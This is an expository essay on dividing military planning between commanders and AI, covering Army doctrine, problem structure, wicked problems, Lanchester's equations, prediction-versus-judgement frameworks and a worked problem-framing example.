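# How commanders and AI divide the work on ill-structured military problems

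## Background: commanders, staffs and the structure of military problems

In military planning, the commander and staff of a headquarters turn a mission into orders that their units can carry out. The commander is the officer with authority over the force and responsibility for what it does. The staff are the officers and sergeants who gather information, do the calculations and write the orders in the commander's name. Headquarters now also give part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), which can read orders, draft plans and suggest ways of carrying out a mission far faster than a human staff can. A common view is that AI should do the routine work, while human commanders should keep the problems whose nature is in dispute. Whether that division is sound depends on what commanders and staffs do and on how military problems differ in kind.

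### What a commander decides and what a staff does

The US Army divides planning into conceptual and detailed parts. Conceptual planning establishes what the situation is, what the problem in it is, which conditions should hold when the operation ends (the end state), and the broad sequence for producing them. Detailed planning turns this approach into a plan that units can execute. Much of it is arithmetic, such as working out movement tables, fuel consumption, weapon effects and the time a column needs to cover a given distance. Under *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process* (2019), the Army's manual on how headquarters plan and run operations, the commander personally leads conceptual planning and leaves most of the detail to the staff.

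The two parts constrain each other. A commander may want to attack early, but if the staff calculates that half the force will reach port three weeks late, the broad approach has to change. A commander who never looks at the staff's calculations may hold on to an idea that the force can't carry out.

The commander's main written contribution is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, key tasks and the conditions that make up the end state. Subordinates use it when the plan no longer fits events and they have to improvise towards the same end. For the same reason, Army planners are supposed to leave much of the "how" to the units below them. Armies call this style mission command.

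Commanders who have a staff plan mainly by the military decision-making process (MDMP), which has seven steps:

1. Receipt of mission: an order, or a warning that one is coming, arrives from the higher headquarters.
2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what the order requires.
3. Course of action (COA) development: the staff drafts candidate plans, each of which is a COA.
4. COA analysis: the staff plays each COA through against what the enemy might do.
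5. COA comparison: the staff weighs the COAs against one another.
6. COA approval: the commander chooses.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition: the staff writes the order, sends it out and hands the plan to the people who will run it.

The output of each step feeds the next, though staffs redo earlier steps as they learn more. This takes time, so when a fight is already under way and planning time is short, commanders and staffs commonly use a quicker method, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process. They draw on experience and intuition to develop a single COA that is good enough and fits the existing intent, rather than searching for the best of several. Companies and smaller units have no formal staff, and their leaders use a simpler eight-step routine called troop leading procedures. The Army therefore already accepts a worse plan to get one sooner, because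 comparing several COAs takes hours. Software that drafts COAs in minutes is appealing in good part for the same reason.

In practice, staffs depart from this sequence. *Planning*, a U.S. Army article on avoidable errors in the MDMP, says that commanders are often absent from planning and that staffs skip mission analysis and "jump right to course of action development". Under doctrine, commanders should give guidance when the higher headquarters' order arrives, when mission analysis ends, and before the order becomes final, but not all commanders do. A tool that sped up only the third step, course of action development, would make it easier for staffs to skip mission analysis.

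A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision but has no authority to make it. A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each action before the system takes it, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they supervise and can intervene. A commander who approves a COA drafted by software is in the loop, whether they spend an afternoon examining it or sign it quickly.

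### Linear systems and two kinds of complexity

The U.S. Army developed its vocabulary for sorting problems during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In January 2008 its Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) published Pamphlet 525-5-500, *Commander's Appreciation and Campaign Design*. The pamphlet grew out of three years of seminars and wargames, and TRADOC issued it as an experimental concept that could shape later doctrine. Its categories are definitions meant to aid thinking, not experimental findings. They have lasted because they describe something officers recognised from their own tours.

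The scheme starts from the linear system, which has four properties. Proportionality means that a larger input gives a larger output, as when a driver presses harder on the accelerator and the car speeds up more. Replication means that the same input under the same conditions always gets the same response. Additivity means that the whole equals the sum of its parts, so an analyst can take the system apart, study each piece and add up the results. The last property, demonstrable cause and effect, follows largely from replication, since a driver who has pressed the pedal many times knows what makes the car go faster.

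"Linear" here describes a system in the world. The word means something different when people apply it to how a person or a machine reasons.

A lot of military work is close to linear. Twice as many tanks on the same road burn roughly twice the fuel, and a planner can work out each company's needs separately and add them up. A system like this may still have an enormous number of parts. The pamphlet calls this structural complexity and gives the example of a microchip with billions of circuits whose responses are entirely predictable.

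Interactive complexity, by contrast, rises with the freedom of each part to act and the number of links between the parts, so even a system with very few parts can be unpredictable. The U.S. Army pamphlet's example is a small group of friends. All four properties of linearity fail in such a system. A minor act can have a huge effect, and the same act may work once and backfire later. Because the behaviour comes from the links, an analyst can't explain it by taking the system apart.

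War has both kinds of complexity, and planners get into trouble when they mistake one for the other. *War planning for wicked problems*, an Armed Forces Journal essay on American joint planning, describes one such mistake. Over decades, the US military refined a system for planning deployment, which means getting forces to a theatre. Deployment has a vast number of parts, but it is essentially an engineering problem, and the system handled it well. Planners then assumed that the same process would work for deciding how to fight once the forces had arrived. The essay argues that several generations of planners learned to look for engineering solutions to a contest with a thinking adversary.

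A tactic that works once against a thinking adversary may not work again, because the adversary adapts. In Lebanon in the summer of 2006, Hezbollah was learning in short cycles, so the Israeli army set up a centre that collected the lessons of each day's fighting, printed them as digests and got them down to company level by the next day. Both sides were adjusting so quickly that a tactic's success at the start of a week was poor evidence that it would work at the end of it.

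### Well-, medium- and ill-structured problems

The pamphlet sorts problems into three types by how much competent professionals agree about them. The table describes each type, and its last row gives the pamphlet's own examples.

| | Well-structured | Medium-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring the problem | The problem is self-evident | Professionals easily agree what the problem is | Professionals struggle to agree, and have to settle on a shared hypothesis as a starting point |
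| Finding a solution | One right answer, perhaps hard to find | Possibly several right answers; dispute over which is best, but agreement is possible on the end state | Dispute over how to solve it, what end state to seek and whether anyone can reach it |
| Executing it | Perfect the technique | Perfect the technique and adjust the solution | Perfect the technique, adjust the solution and revise the framing of the problem |
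| Iteration | None needed | Needed to find the best solution | Needed to find the best solution and to correct the understanding of the problem |
| Example | Tank gunnery | A battalion defence | "Fix Ramadi" |

Tank gunnery is a well-structured problem. It has one correct solution, which a manual describes, and crews succeed by practising until they can apply it fast and under stress. Such a problem can still be very hard, because the category depends on agreement rather than difficulty.

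In a battalion defence, several hundred soldiers try to hold a piece of ground. There is a manual for this too. Any group of competent officers will agree on the task, its subordinate tasks and what success would look like. They may well disagree about where to put the anti-tank weapons and how much to hold in reserve, because the manual gives only general principles, which the officers have to apply to a specific hill and a specific enemy. The same defence on the same ground can beat one enemy commander and fail against another with identical forces, solely because the two sides interact differently.

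A battalion defence is a medium-structured problem, a case that many arguments about AI and command leave out. It is dangerous and uncertain, and the enemy is trying to spoil the plan, but these features do not make a problem ill-structured as long as professionals agree on what the problem is and how it should end. A rule that commanders should keep the ill-structured problems for themselves therefore does not settle who, or what, should draft the plan for a battalion defence.

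The pamphlet uses "complexity" somewhat inconsistently. Its table labels the medium type "structurally complex", its text attributes the uncertainty of a battalion defence to interactive complexity, and a later passage uses "complexity" to mean lack of structure. It is safer to separate interactive complexity, which is how a system behaves, from problem structure, which is whether professionals agree on what they are dealing with. Problems with more interactive complexity are often less structured, which is presumably why the pamphlet merges the two ideas, but the battalion defence has a good deal of interactive complexity and a settled structure.

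Ramadi was a different kind of problem. In June 2006 the Army ordered Colonel Sean MacFarland, who commanded the 1st Brigade of the 1st Armored Division, to move from Tal Afar in northern Iraq to Ramadi in the west, a city held by insurgents. MacFarland described the guidance as very broad: "Fix Ramadi, but don't destroy it. Don't do a Fallujah." The assault on Fallujah in November 2004 had cleared that city of insurgents but heavily damaged it. MacFarland therefore knew one method he could not use, but had no description of the end state beyond the word "fix". He had to build relations with the residents and take the city back without a general assault. He also had to explain the problem to his superiors, because they had not explained it to him. One officer might have attributed the trouble in Ramadi to a shortage of troops and another to the absence of any government that residents trusted,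 and the brigade would have done different things depending on which explanation its commander accepted.

The pamphlet compares Ramadi with the situation of a brigade commander in West Germany in the 1980s, waiting for a Warsaw Pact attack. That war would have been far larger and more destructive than anything in Ramadi. Yet the army group and the division would have framed the problem before orders reached the brigade, and the brigade commander would have had to plan within doctrine and the division's order. How much structure a problem has for one headquarters depends partly on how much of the work another headquarters has already done, so the same war can be ill-structured for the most senior commanders and well-structured for a tank crew.

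A single mission can include more than one type of problem. However the brigade interpreted "fix", it first had to drive from Tal Afar to Ramadi, and a road march can be planned from tables. The pamphlet treats military planning as a mixture of designing, which frames an unfamiliar problem, and engineering, which works out the details within that frame. The less structured the problem, the larger the share of designing. A headquarters therefore has to divide the labour within each problem, since assigning whole problems to either people or machines will often be too crude.

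One weakness of a definition based on professional agreement is that professionals can agree and be wrong. According to the U.S. Army pamphlet, planners who do not make a deliberate effort to understand the situation fall back on doctrinal norms and build plans from familiar patterns. A staff that does this will mistake an ill-structured problem for a medium-structured one, and nothing in the process will reveal the mistake, because everyone agrees. Staffs faced this risk long before headquarters had language models.

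### Wicked problems

The idea of ill-structured problems came from civilian planning. In 1972 Horst Rittel, a professor of design at the University of California, Berkeley, described a class of socially complex problems that he called "wicked", meaning extremely difficult. Rittel and Melvin Webber developed the idea in a 1973 article, "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning". The Army adopted their description with slight changes, renamed the problems "ill-structured", and listed eleven features. Four of these features matter most for dividing work between commanders and machines.

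An ill-structured problem has no definitive formulation. With a tame problem, a planner can write down everything needed to solve it before starting work. With an ill-structured one, the information a planner needs depends on how the planner defines the problem, and the definition already suggests a solution. A planner who blames an insurgency on a failed regional economy will ask for data on jobs and propose public works, while one who blames bad government will ask who appoints the police chief. Neither can collect all the facts before defining the problem, because there is no neutral list of relevant facts. The pamphlet adds that objective conditions do exist, but planners construct the interpretation that turns those conditions into a problem to solve, and the test of an interpretation is whether it proves useful.

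The second feature is novelty, because every ill-structured problem is unique in essential respects. History may help with parts of it, but the goals, parties and culture differ each time, so planners cannot adapt a standard template as they do under tactical doctrine. This is a disadvantage for any planner that works mainly from past cases, whether a staff officer relying on manuals or an AI model relying on a very large training set.

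Ill-structured problems also have no stopping rule. Work on them continues until leaders judge the situation good enough, or until will, interest or resources run out. Commanders cannot calculate when the situation is good enough, because different parties will judge the same result by different standards.

Finally, every attempt is irreversible, because an operation changes the situation it was meant to improve and the command cannot restore the original conditions to try another plan. The results may also take a long time to appear, and by then the command will have taken several other actions, so it can be hard to tell which action caused which result. This deprives both people and machines of the clear feedback they usually learn from.

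Of the four features, the lack of a definitive formulation and the lack of a stopping rule best distinguish ill-structured problems. The other two also apply to a battalion defence, since a failed one is irreversible because soldiers die, and each enemy commander is in some way new. But officers can say what a defence is for and can tell whether it held, whereas in Ramadi they first had to decide what would count as success.

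The pamphlet therefore advises a commander to go straight to mission analysis if professionals agree on how to solve the problem and the mission from above is complete and well framed. If they disagree, the mission does not suit the problem, or the higher headquarters has given no clear guidance, the commander should work to understand the problem before planning. Deciding what the problem is before planning how to solve it is called problem framing.

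### What current doctrine keeps

The ideas entered doctrine proper in March 2010, when the U.S. Army added "design" to its planning manual, *FM 5-0*, as a companion to the MDMP for complex and uncertain conditions. *Unleashing Design*, a U.S. Army article explaining the change, describes problems ranging from simple and well-structured to complex and ill-structured. The Army rescinded the manual in 2012 but kept its substance.

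The U.S. Army's ADP 5-0 (July 2019) keeps the split between conceptual and detailed planning and has a separate method for conceptual planning, the Army design methodology. Commanders use it when the problem is difficult to identify, the end state is unclear, or a COA is not self-evident. The manual does not use the 2008 labels here, but the first two conditions are close to the old definition of an ill-structured problem. The third is looser, because even a battalion defence rarely has a self-evident COA. Read literally, the manual therefore recommends the design methodology for many medium-structured problems as well. It also keeps the idea that understanding may have to change midway, and calls this reframing. The commander and staff revisit what they believe about the situation, the problem and the end state.

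In the manual, the MDMP has seven steps with defined inputs and outputs. The design methodology has characteristic activities, but the manual prescribes no set of steps for it and no single way to do it. A software developer who wants to automate the MDMP can therefore start from a list of the products that each step requires, but has much less to start from when automating the design methodology.

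According to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, FM 5-0 returned in 2022 as a dedicated planning manual and took in planning material from FM 6-0. The Army updated it in November 2024. Two months later, the Breaking Doctrine podcast episode *FM 5-0 Writing Team Talks* (2025) covered when to use the MDMP and when to use its rapid alternative, why troop leading procedures had changed, and the format of orders. The planning methods of 2019 therefore remain in use, and the Army has focused on how to choose between them.

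The main planning sequence in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations*, in effect since June 2026, includes "framing the problem" in its opening stage, before the commander's initial guidance and mission analysis. A NATO staff that follows the sequence therefore has to consider at the outset whether its order frames the problem correctly. An American staff that starts the MDMP on receipt of an order can reach mission analysis without asking this, unless its commander decides to use the design methodology.

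## What it means to call machine reasoning fast but linear

The usual argument for leaving ill-structured problems to human commanders is that machines reason fast but linearly, while war is non-linear. When "linear" describes a system, it has an exact meaning, which is that effects are proportional, repeatable and additive. When it describes reasoning, it has at least four looser meanings. It can mean that a machine computes only linear functions, works through a problem one step at a time, optimises within a frame someone else has set, or projects past patterns into the future. Writers on command switch between these meanings, although they are not equally true of machines.

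### Four meanings of "linear"

The mathematical meaning of "linear" is the easiest to test, and modern AI doesn't fit it. A linear function multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Neural networks, the type of program behind today's language models, do this in each layer, but then apply a function whose graph isn't a straight line, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. As a result, the effect of two inputs together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one unit has two inputs, one for infantry and one for tanks, each set to 1 if the force has them and 0 if not. The unit adds the inputs, subtracts 1 and turns any negative result into zero. Infantry alone give 0, tanks alone give 0, and the two together give 1. Large networks contain enormous numbers of such units, and training can fit them to very irregular relationships.

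Analysts were calculating non-linear outcomes in war long before neural networks. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a fight in which every shooter aims at individual targets. Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing. If A and B are the strengths of two equally good forces, and k is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units, then:

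dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dA/dB = B/A, or A dA = B dB. A² − B² therefore stays the same for the whole fight, which is why analysts call this the square law. If 80 tanks meet 80 tanks, the model has both sides wiped out. If one side brings 100 tanks instead, it wins with √(100² − 80²) = 60 left, so starting with 20 more tanks leaves it with 60 more at the end. If the side with 100 meets the same 80 enemy tanks as two groups of 40, one after the other, it has about 92 tanks left after the first fight and 82 after the second. It loses about 18 tanks this way, compared with 40 in a single battle. A pocket calculator can compute these results, even though they are neither proportional nor additive.

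The example also shows that "linear" has more than one meaning. A mathematician would call both of Lanchester's equations linear, because they never multiply one force's strength by the other's. A program can solve them by subtracting small losses thousands of times in a row, and these simple steps produce the non-linear outcome. For unaimed fire into an area, the usual equations multiply A by B, so they are non-linear. Yet analysts call the result the linear law, since 100 tanks then beat 80 with 20 left, however the enemy divides its force. The model ignores terrain, retreat and surprise, so its accuracy for a real battle depends on whether those omissions matter.

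When many officers call machine reasoning linear, they mean something closer to step-by-step processing. Thom Hawkins, Erin Zaroukian and Adrienne Raglin write for the Modern War Institute at West Point that early AI systems followed chains of yes-or-no decisions that developers had copied from an expert. These systems gave definite answers, but only within that expert's view of the world, and they handled uncertainty poorly. A language model uses probabilities instead, so it may give different answers to the same question.

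Language models produce text one piece after another, and chain-of-thought prompting makes them more sequential still by having them write out intermediate steps, which tends to improve their answers. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Hawkins and colleagues recount that researchers saw models of a certain size make this kind of error much as people do, and that the errors became rarer when the models reasoned in steps. A model working in sequence can still go back to an earlier step, as can a staff following the MDMP. In this sense, "linear" describes both the model and the staff, and it isn't obviously a fault in either.

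A more serious limitation is that a system that optimises inside a fixed frame cannot tell when the frame is wrong. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, notes that a developer might model combat as a game that a side wins by destroying more enemies and preserving more of its own force. Modern AI could excel at that game. But suppose a brigade's purpose is to keep a bridge open so that another force can cross. A program that scores plans by the ratio of losses will give up the bridge whenever the ground behind it is better for killing tanks. It can search millions of variations without finding the mistake, because the mistake is in the score. A language model is less restricted, since it can read the order and a user can ask it whether the stated objective makes sense. Only experiments can settle whether it raises the question unprompted and whether its answer is any good.

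The remaining meaning, extrapolation from past patterns, has long figured in arguments about military software. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Lindsay revives the objections Parnas published. Parnas argued that fire-control software has to assume certain characteristics of enemy weapons, that the enemy can change some of them on the day of battle, and that nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before then. Military software normally becomes reliable as people repair it in the field. Parnas had heard of programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships, and of debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

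Parnas was writing about rules that programmers wrote by hand, so the weakness isn't unique to machine learning. Any planner who relies on past cases has it, including an officer who has memorized the enemy's doctrine. The practical question is how soon the planner notices that the pattern has broken and how the planner then responds. The two senses of "linear" that could matter for command are reasoning within a fixed frame and relying on patterns that can break.

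### Orientation in Boyd's loop

The political scientist James Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that machines are too linear for command. He bases the argument on the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Soldiers often take the loop as advice to complete it faster than the enemy. Boyd's fuller version gives most weight to orientation, the picture of the world through which people interpret what they observe. Heritage, culture, earlier experience and unfolding events shape that picture. It then shapes what people look for, which choices they consider and how they act, and the results change the picture again.

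Johnson argues that observations mean little without orientation. Two officers may watch the same trucks leave a city, but only the one who served there last year knows that the trucks leave every harvest. Johnson also argues that opponents adapt, while machine learning infers from data, which in war are often scarce, biased or planted by the enemy. There are hardly any data on nuclear crises, so developers would have to rely on simulations. People facing something new can use abduction, reasoning from surprising facts to a hypothesis that would explain them. They can also reflect on their own thinking and fall back on rules of thumb. Johnson concludes that AI can't replace human orientation or even reliably complement it.

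Johnson also doubts that AI can be confined to tactical chores while humans keep the large decisions, an arrangement many people would accept. Johnson argues that tactical decisions have strategic effects, and that the line between informing a decision and making it will blur under pressure. Tired people with too much data tend to defer to a machine. Johnson also cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who points out that a system that chooses what to show people without disclosing what it left out has power over what they can think about. A program that reduces 10,000 reports to a one-page summary has therefore already done some of the commander's orienting.

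This second half doesn't depend on machines being linear. It would also hold for a very capable machine, perhaps more strongly, because people would check its work less.

Johnson uses "linear" loosely, describing the strategy video game StarCraft II, at which AI has excelled, as a relatively controlled and linear environment. But its players hide their forces from each other and respond to each other's moves, so effects in the game are neither proportional nor repeatable. StarCraft does have fixed rules and a fixed definition of winning. Johnson's real objection is to fixed frames and old patterns, and that objection is a strong one. The objection to "static" algorithms is weaker, because that description suited the trained classifiers of 2022 better than the AI agents of 2026, which read new reports as they work. Johnson also cites research showing that computers cannot reproduce the behaviour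 of chaotic systems, where tiny errors at the start grow until they swamp the forecast. That limit applies just as much to a human planner, who knows the starting conditions no better.

The article reports no test comparing people with machines. Johnson grants that human decisions in war are far from perfect and claims only that experience and emotion give people "a sporting chance" of sound political and ethical judgements. In a shorter version for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Johnson called for hypotheses to guide the analysis of empirical data, and the argument still needed such hypotheses.

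### The charge against human planning

Some military researchers argue the opposite, that the linear part of a headquarters is its human procedure. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, call current command practice "linear and time-consuming". By "linear" they mean that the MDMP has many steps done in order, so a flaw found in COA analysis sends everyone back to drafting. They imagine a suite of AI tools that would create, analyse and compare COAs at the same time and keep revising them as reports came in. Officers would correct plans by talking to the system, sketching on a board or moving units in a virtual sandbox, and would make the final choice themselves.

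The paper sets out a vision, illustrated with invented first-person accounts by future soldiers, so it is not evidence that such a suite would work. It also gives a reason for caution about its own programme. Staff procedure is full of repetition, group discussion and restating of ideas. McDowell and colleagues propose that these habits evolved because they help people under stress to understand a plan and trust one another, which keeps a large force working toward the same goal. Attempts to bring in new technology often try to replace these habits, so a headquarters could end up with a better plan that fewer people understood.

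In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025), two officers writing from a Finnish perspective, go further and criticise how planners think as much as the order in which they work. Traditional planning breaks a complex situation into manageable pieces, sets fixed objectives and predicts the enemy's actions well in advance. This habit leads planners to identify a centre of gravity early and aim at it. The centre of gravity is the critical point whose loss is supposed to bring down the enemy's whole system, but if the enemy is decentralised and keeps adapting, that point may have moved by the time they attack. Liikola and Blomvall want groups of AI agents to keep mapping those shifts alongside human planners, and they expect the agents to suggest options that military institutions wouldn't produce.

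They also warn that if a headquarters uses AI mainly to condense information into neat alternatives, it may restore the mechanical style of planning that the technology was supposed to replace. People simplify because their minds are limited, they write, while AI simplifies for computational efficiency and for the goal it is optimising. They offer no trial either, and their examples from Iraq and Afghanistan show that rigid planning failed, but not that AI agents would have done better.

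Both papers are right that a human staff can be linear in the senses that matter. When a staff copies its frame from the higher headquarters, it optimises inside a fixed frame, and when it copies its courses of action from the last exercise, it extends old patterns. Software that learned from that staff's products would probably do the same things faster.

The rigid procedure also makes automation possible. According to Lindsay, how well automation works depends on how far institutions have already standardised the task. Doctrine breaks an operation into steps and templates, which produce consistent data and agreed standards of good work. Such standardisation makes logistics, personnel and administration promising areas for automation, though they attract less attention than armed drones. An army that made its planning as fluid as Liikola and Blomvall want would lose some of the regularity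 its software relies on.

### Dividing work by data and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, give the most exact rule for dividing the work, one that comes from economics and does not use the word "linear". They treat AI as a cheap way to make statistical predictions, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as recognising a tank in a blurred photograph or forecasting the weather. A decision also needs data to predict from and judgement, by which they mean ranking outcomes and saying what each is worth. A program can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Cheap prediction makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, just as cheaper bread leads people to buy more butter.

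Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, differ from Johnson on one point, Boyd's "orient". They equate it with prediction, which machines do well, whereas Johnson holds that machines can't do it. The two sides have different activities in mind. One is filling in missing information, such as working out that an unidentified column is a supply convoy. The other is working out whether the war is about territory or about who governs, which determines what information is missing. Goldfarb and Lindsay would assign this second activity to judgement, since they leave it to people to decide what a machine should predict.

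Their 2020 paper sorts tasks by whether data are plentiful or sparse and whether the judgement is well defined or difficult. The table gives the four combinations with the paper's examples. The last column applies them to an invented case, a brigade ordered to hold a river line for three days while another force gets into position behind it. A town on the enemy's side of the river is still full of civilians.

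| Data | Judgement | Label | Example in the 2020 paper | Task in the brigade's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Defined | Automation advantage | Logistics and administration | Scheduling fuel and ammunition deliveries |
| Sparse | Defined | Automation risk | Targeting error | Releasing the reserve on a preset trigger |
| Plentiful | Difficult | Human-machine teaming | Intelligence and planning | Drafting and comparing COAs |
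| Sparse | Difficult | Human advantage | Strategy and command | Deciding whether to give up the town |

Supplying fuel and ammunition is a well-structured problem. The brigade knows what its vehicles consume, and the commander can state the goal in a sentence, such as "no battalion may fall below a day's supply."

The reserve is the dangerous case because it looks just as simple. The commander has said in advance that the reserve moves as soon as the enemy's main attack reaches the northern crossing. A program can apply that rule instantly, but it lacks reliable data on which attack is the main one, because the enemy is jamming radios and has every reason to stage a feint. Clear instructions and poor data make a system act confidently on a mistake. Clear instructions also make a task look ready for automation, so a hurried headquarters is most likely to go wrong when the instructions are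 clear but the data are poor.

The staff has plenty of material for the COAs: maps, doctrine, unit reports and the order itself. But the alternatives trade ground against casualties and time, and no formula determines how much weight each should get. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to help here as long as people put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing it. In deciding what to do about the town, the commander would have to weigh civilian lives against the brigade's ability to finish its task, with little idea of what the enemy would do there.

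A task can move to a different cell of the table in the middle of a battle. Once the enemy hits the fuel depots and jams the unit reports, the delivery schedule moves from the first row to the second. An intelligent opponent has a reason to cause such shifts, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to respond to a machine that predicts well by changing the problem. Even a task that stays in its cell can depend on bad judgement elsewhere. Goldfarb and Lindsay observe in *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, that perfect just-in-time resupply could not have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined Ukrainian resistance in 2022.

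It has become harder to say how much data counts as plentiful since they wrote. They had in mind systems that learn one task from examples of it. A general language model is trained on a vast amount of text and uses that training for every task. The text includes a good deal of military history, which may or may not be relevant to a particular river line this week.

The larger difficulty is the claim that judgement stays human. A language model will readily rank outcomes and give its reasons, so if judgement were only ranking outcomes, machines could already do it. The model's ranking doesn't count as the brigade's because nobody has given the model authority over the soldiers or the town. Brenner makes a similar point about strategic decisions in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, arguing that the more consequential they are, the less people will want machines alone to make them. That may be correct,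 but it is a claim about authority and doesn't show that a model's ranking would be worse than a commander's.

Lindsay later tested war in more detail against eight conditions for tasks that suit machine learning, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had published in 2017. Lindsay finds that war fits nearly all of them poorly. It rarely has well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of comparable cases or clear feedback. It requires long chains of reasoning, explanations that will stand up in a court martial, and often physical skill. Only tolerance for error is easier to find, because commanders accept some mistakes as part of fighting, though not in a hostage rescue or with nuclear weapons.

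Part of the list is out of date. Machine learning in 2017 couldn't handle long chains of reasoning that draw on broad background knowledge, but models now do so routinely. The conditions about data, feedback and stability still apply because they describe war rather than the machine, so better models don't remove them. The stability condition requires that the thing a machine is learning not change quickly. Lindsay notes the irony that AI would undermine this condition of its own success if it sped up war, as its advocates promise.

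### Who gives a problem its structure

Goldfarb and Lindsay's rule applies to tasks that are already defined, but someone first has to divide the mission into tasks. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote about this problem in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and he treated "ill-structured" as a leftover category for any problem that is not well structured.

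Simon listed what a fully well-structured problem would need. A machine must be able to apply a definite test for a solution. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal, every state in between, the permitted moves and all relevant knowledge. If the solution involves acting on the world, the solver's model must predict the effects with complete accuracy. All of this must take only a practicable amount of computing. The brigade's fuel schedule comes close to meeting these requirements. The accuracy requirement alone rules out the problem of planning the brigade's defence, because nobody has a perfect model of the enemy.

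Simon thought the world contained hardly any well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody had formalised for a solver. For example, choosing one chess move can be a well-structured problem if the player settles for an approximate score of each position. Over a whole game, though, the player keeps having to redefine the problem, because moves are irrevocable and the opponent's replies are often unexpected. Simon called chess well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

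Simon uses "ill-structured" differently from the U.S. Army, which classifies problems by whether professionals agree. Proving a theorem can be ill-structured for Simon, even though every mathematician agrees on the goal, because the solver may have to bring in ideas that no one listed in advance. A battalion defence is also ill-structured by Simon's standard, but the Army calls it medium-structured. Under both definitions, structure depends partly on the solver's resources and on how much preparation someone has done, so the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems moves when either changes. In 1973, when Simon was writing, the best chess programs were mediocre. They now beat every human player, although chess is still as ill-structured in the large as it was then.

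A headquarters therefore can't tell from a mission's label how much of it a machine can do. Once MacFarland's brigade in Ramadi had decided what "fix" meant, its work included siting outposts and scheduling convoys, which a manual or a program could help with. The parts still had to fit together, because an outpost placed to suit the convoys might antagonise the residents whose trust the brigade needed.

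Critics had already objected that the real work of solving a problem is structuring it. Simon and his longtime collaborator Allen Newell replied that, if so, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem. Simon still conceded that much of the effort goes into structuring. The reply works for puzzles and chess games, which come in series, but it is weaker for a mission like Ramadi, which is always new in its essential respects.

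### Open-ended work in 2026

How well machines handle problems that nobody has fully prepared for them is an empirical question. Their skill at forecasting is only a partial guide, because forecasting involves only what Goldfarb and Lindsay call prediction. Someone else has to choose the question and decide what will count as the answer. An onlooker's forecast also seldom changes the event, whereas a commander who predicts an attack in the north and moves the reserve there gives the enemy a reason to attack in the south. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise, partly because adversaries will corrupt the data. Better forecasts would also help little with a question that nobody thought to ask.

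A closer test would use work whose quality professionals dispute, and the AI company Anthropic published one in 2026. Its benchmark, TASTE, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to identify which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model tested, Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time at its highest effort setting.

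However, a reply in the comments on *TASTE*, a post presenting the results, confirmed that the researchers agreed better than chance only after they had discussed and revised their scores, and that the models were not allowed to do the same. The researchers began much as a staff does with an ill-structured problem, with no common view, and built one by talking. Unlike a staff, they had no opponent working to spoil whichever proposal they preferred. A test of this sort can show whether a model shares the view they arrived at, but not whether that view was right. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

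## Framing the problem

The researchers in Anthropic's test argued over existing proposals, but a commander with an ill-structured problem has to frame it first. ADRP 5-0, a U.S. Army reference publication from May 2012, explains the Army design methodology with an example. According to the bookseller Blackwell's, the Army merged that publication into ADP 5-0 in 2019 and moved the detail on design to a separate manual, ATP 5-0.1. The Lightning Press' *Army Design Methodology (ADM)*, an extract from a commercial handbook of more recent doctrine, describes the same main activities.

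### From the present state to a broad approach

The commander forms a planning team from the staff, subordinate commanders and outside partners. The team describes the present state using guidance from higher command and whatever anyone knows about the area. It draws a diagram of the actors who matter, such as governments, armies, criminal groups and companies, with lines showing what each provides to the others. It then writes a short narrative to explain the diagram.

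The U.S. Army's example is an invented country called Newland, ruled by the dictator General E. He stays in power because the Newland defence force controls the population. Drug cartels pay the regime for sanctuary. Two foreign countries equip the defence force and give the regime legitimacy. More than 100,000 people have fled to neighbouring Country Z in six months, and Newland's troops have clashed with Country Z on the border in the last three weeks.

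Next the team describes the desired end state, which must meet higher authorities' objectives. To keep it realistic, the team considers what each actor would tend to do without interference and what each could become. For Newland, the end state is a friendly democracy that no longer shelters criminals and whose army answers to society.

The team then asks how the present differs from the desired state and what is preventing US forces from reaching it. In the sample problem statement, the obstacle is the defence force, rather than the cartels or General E, who is the obvious answer. The defence force has crushed opposition for over forty years, its leaders are close to the cartels, and it has already produced two dictators, so removing General E would probably lead to a third.

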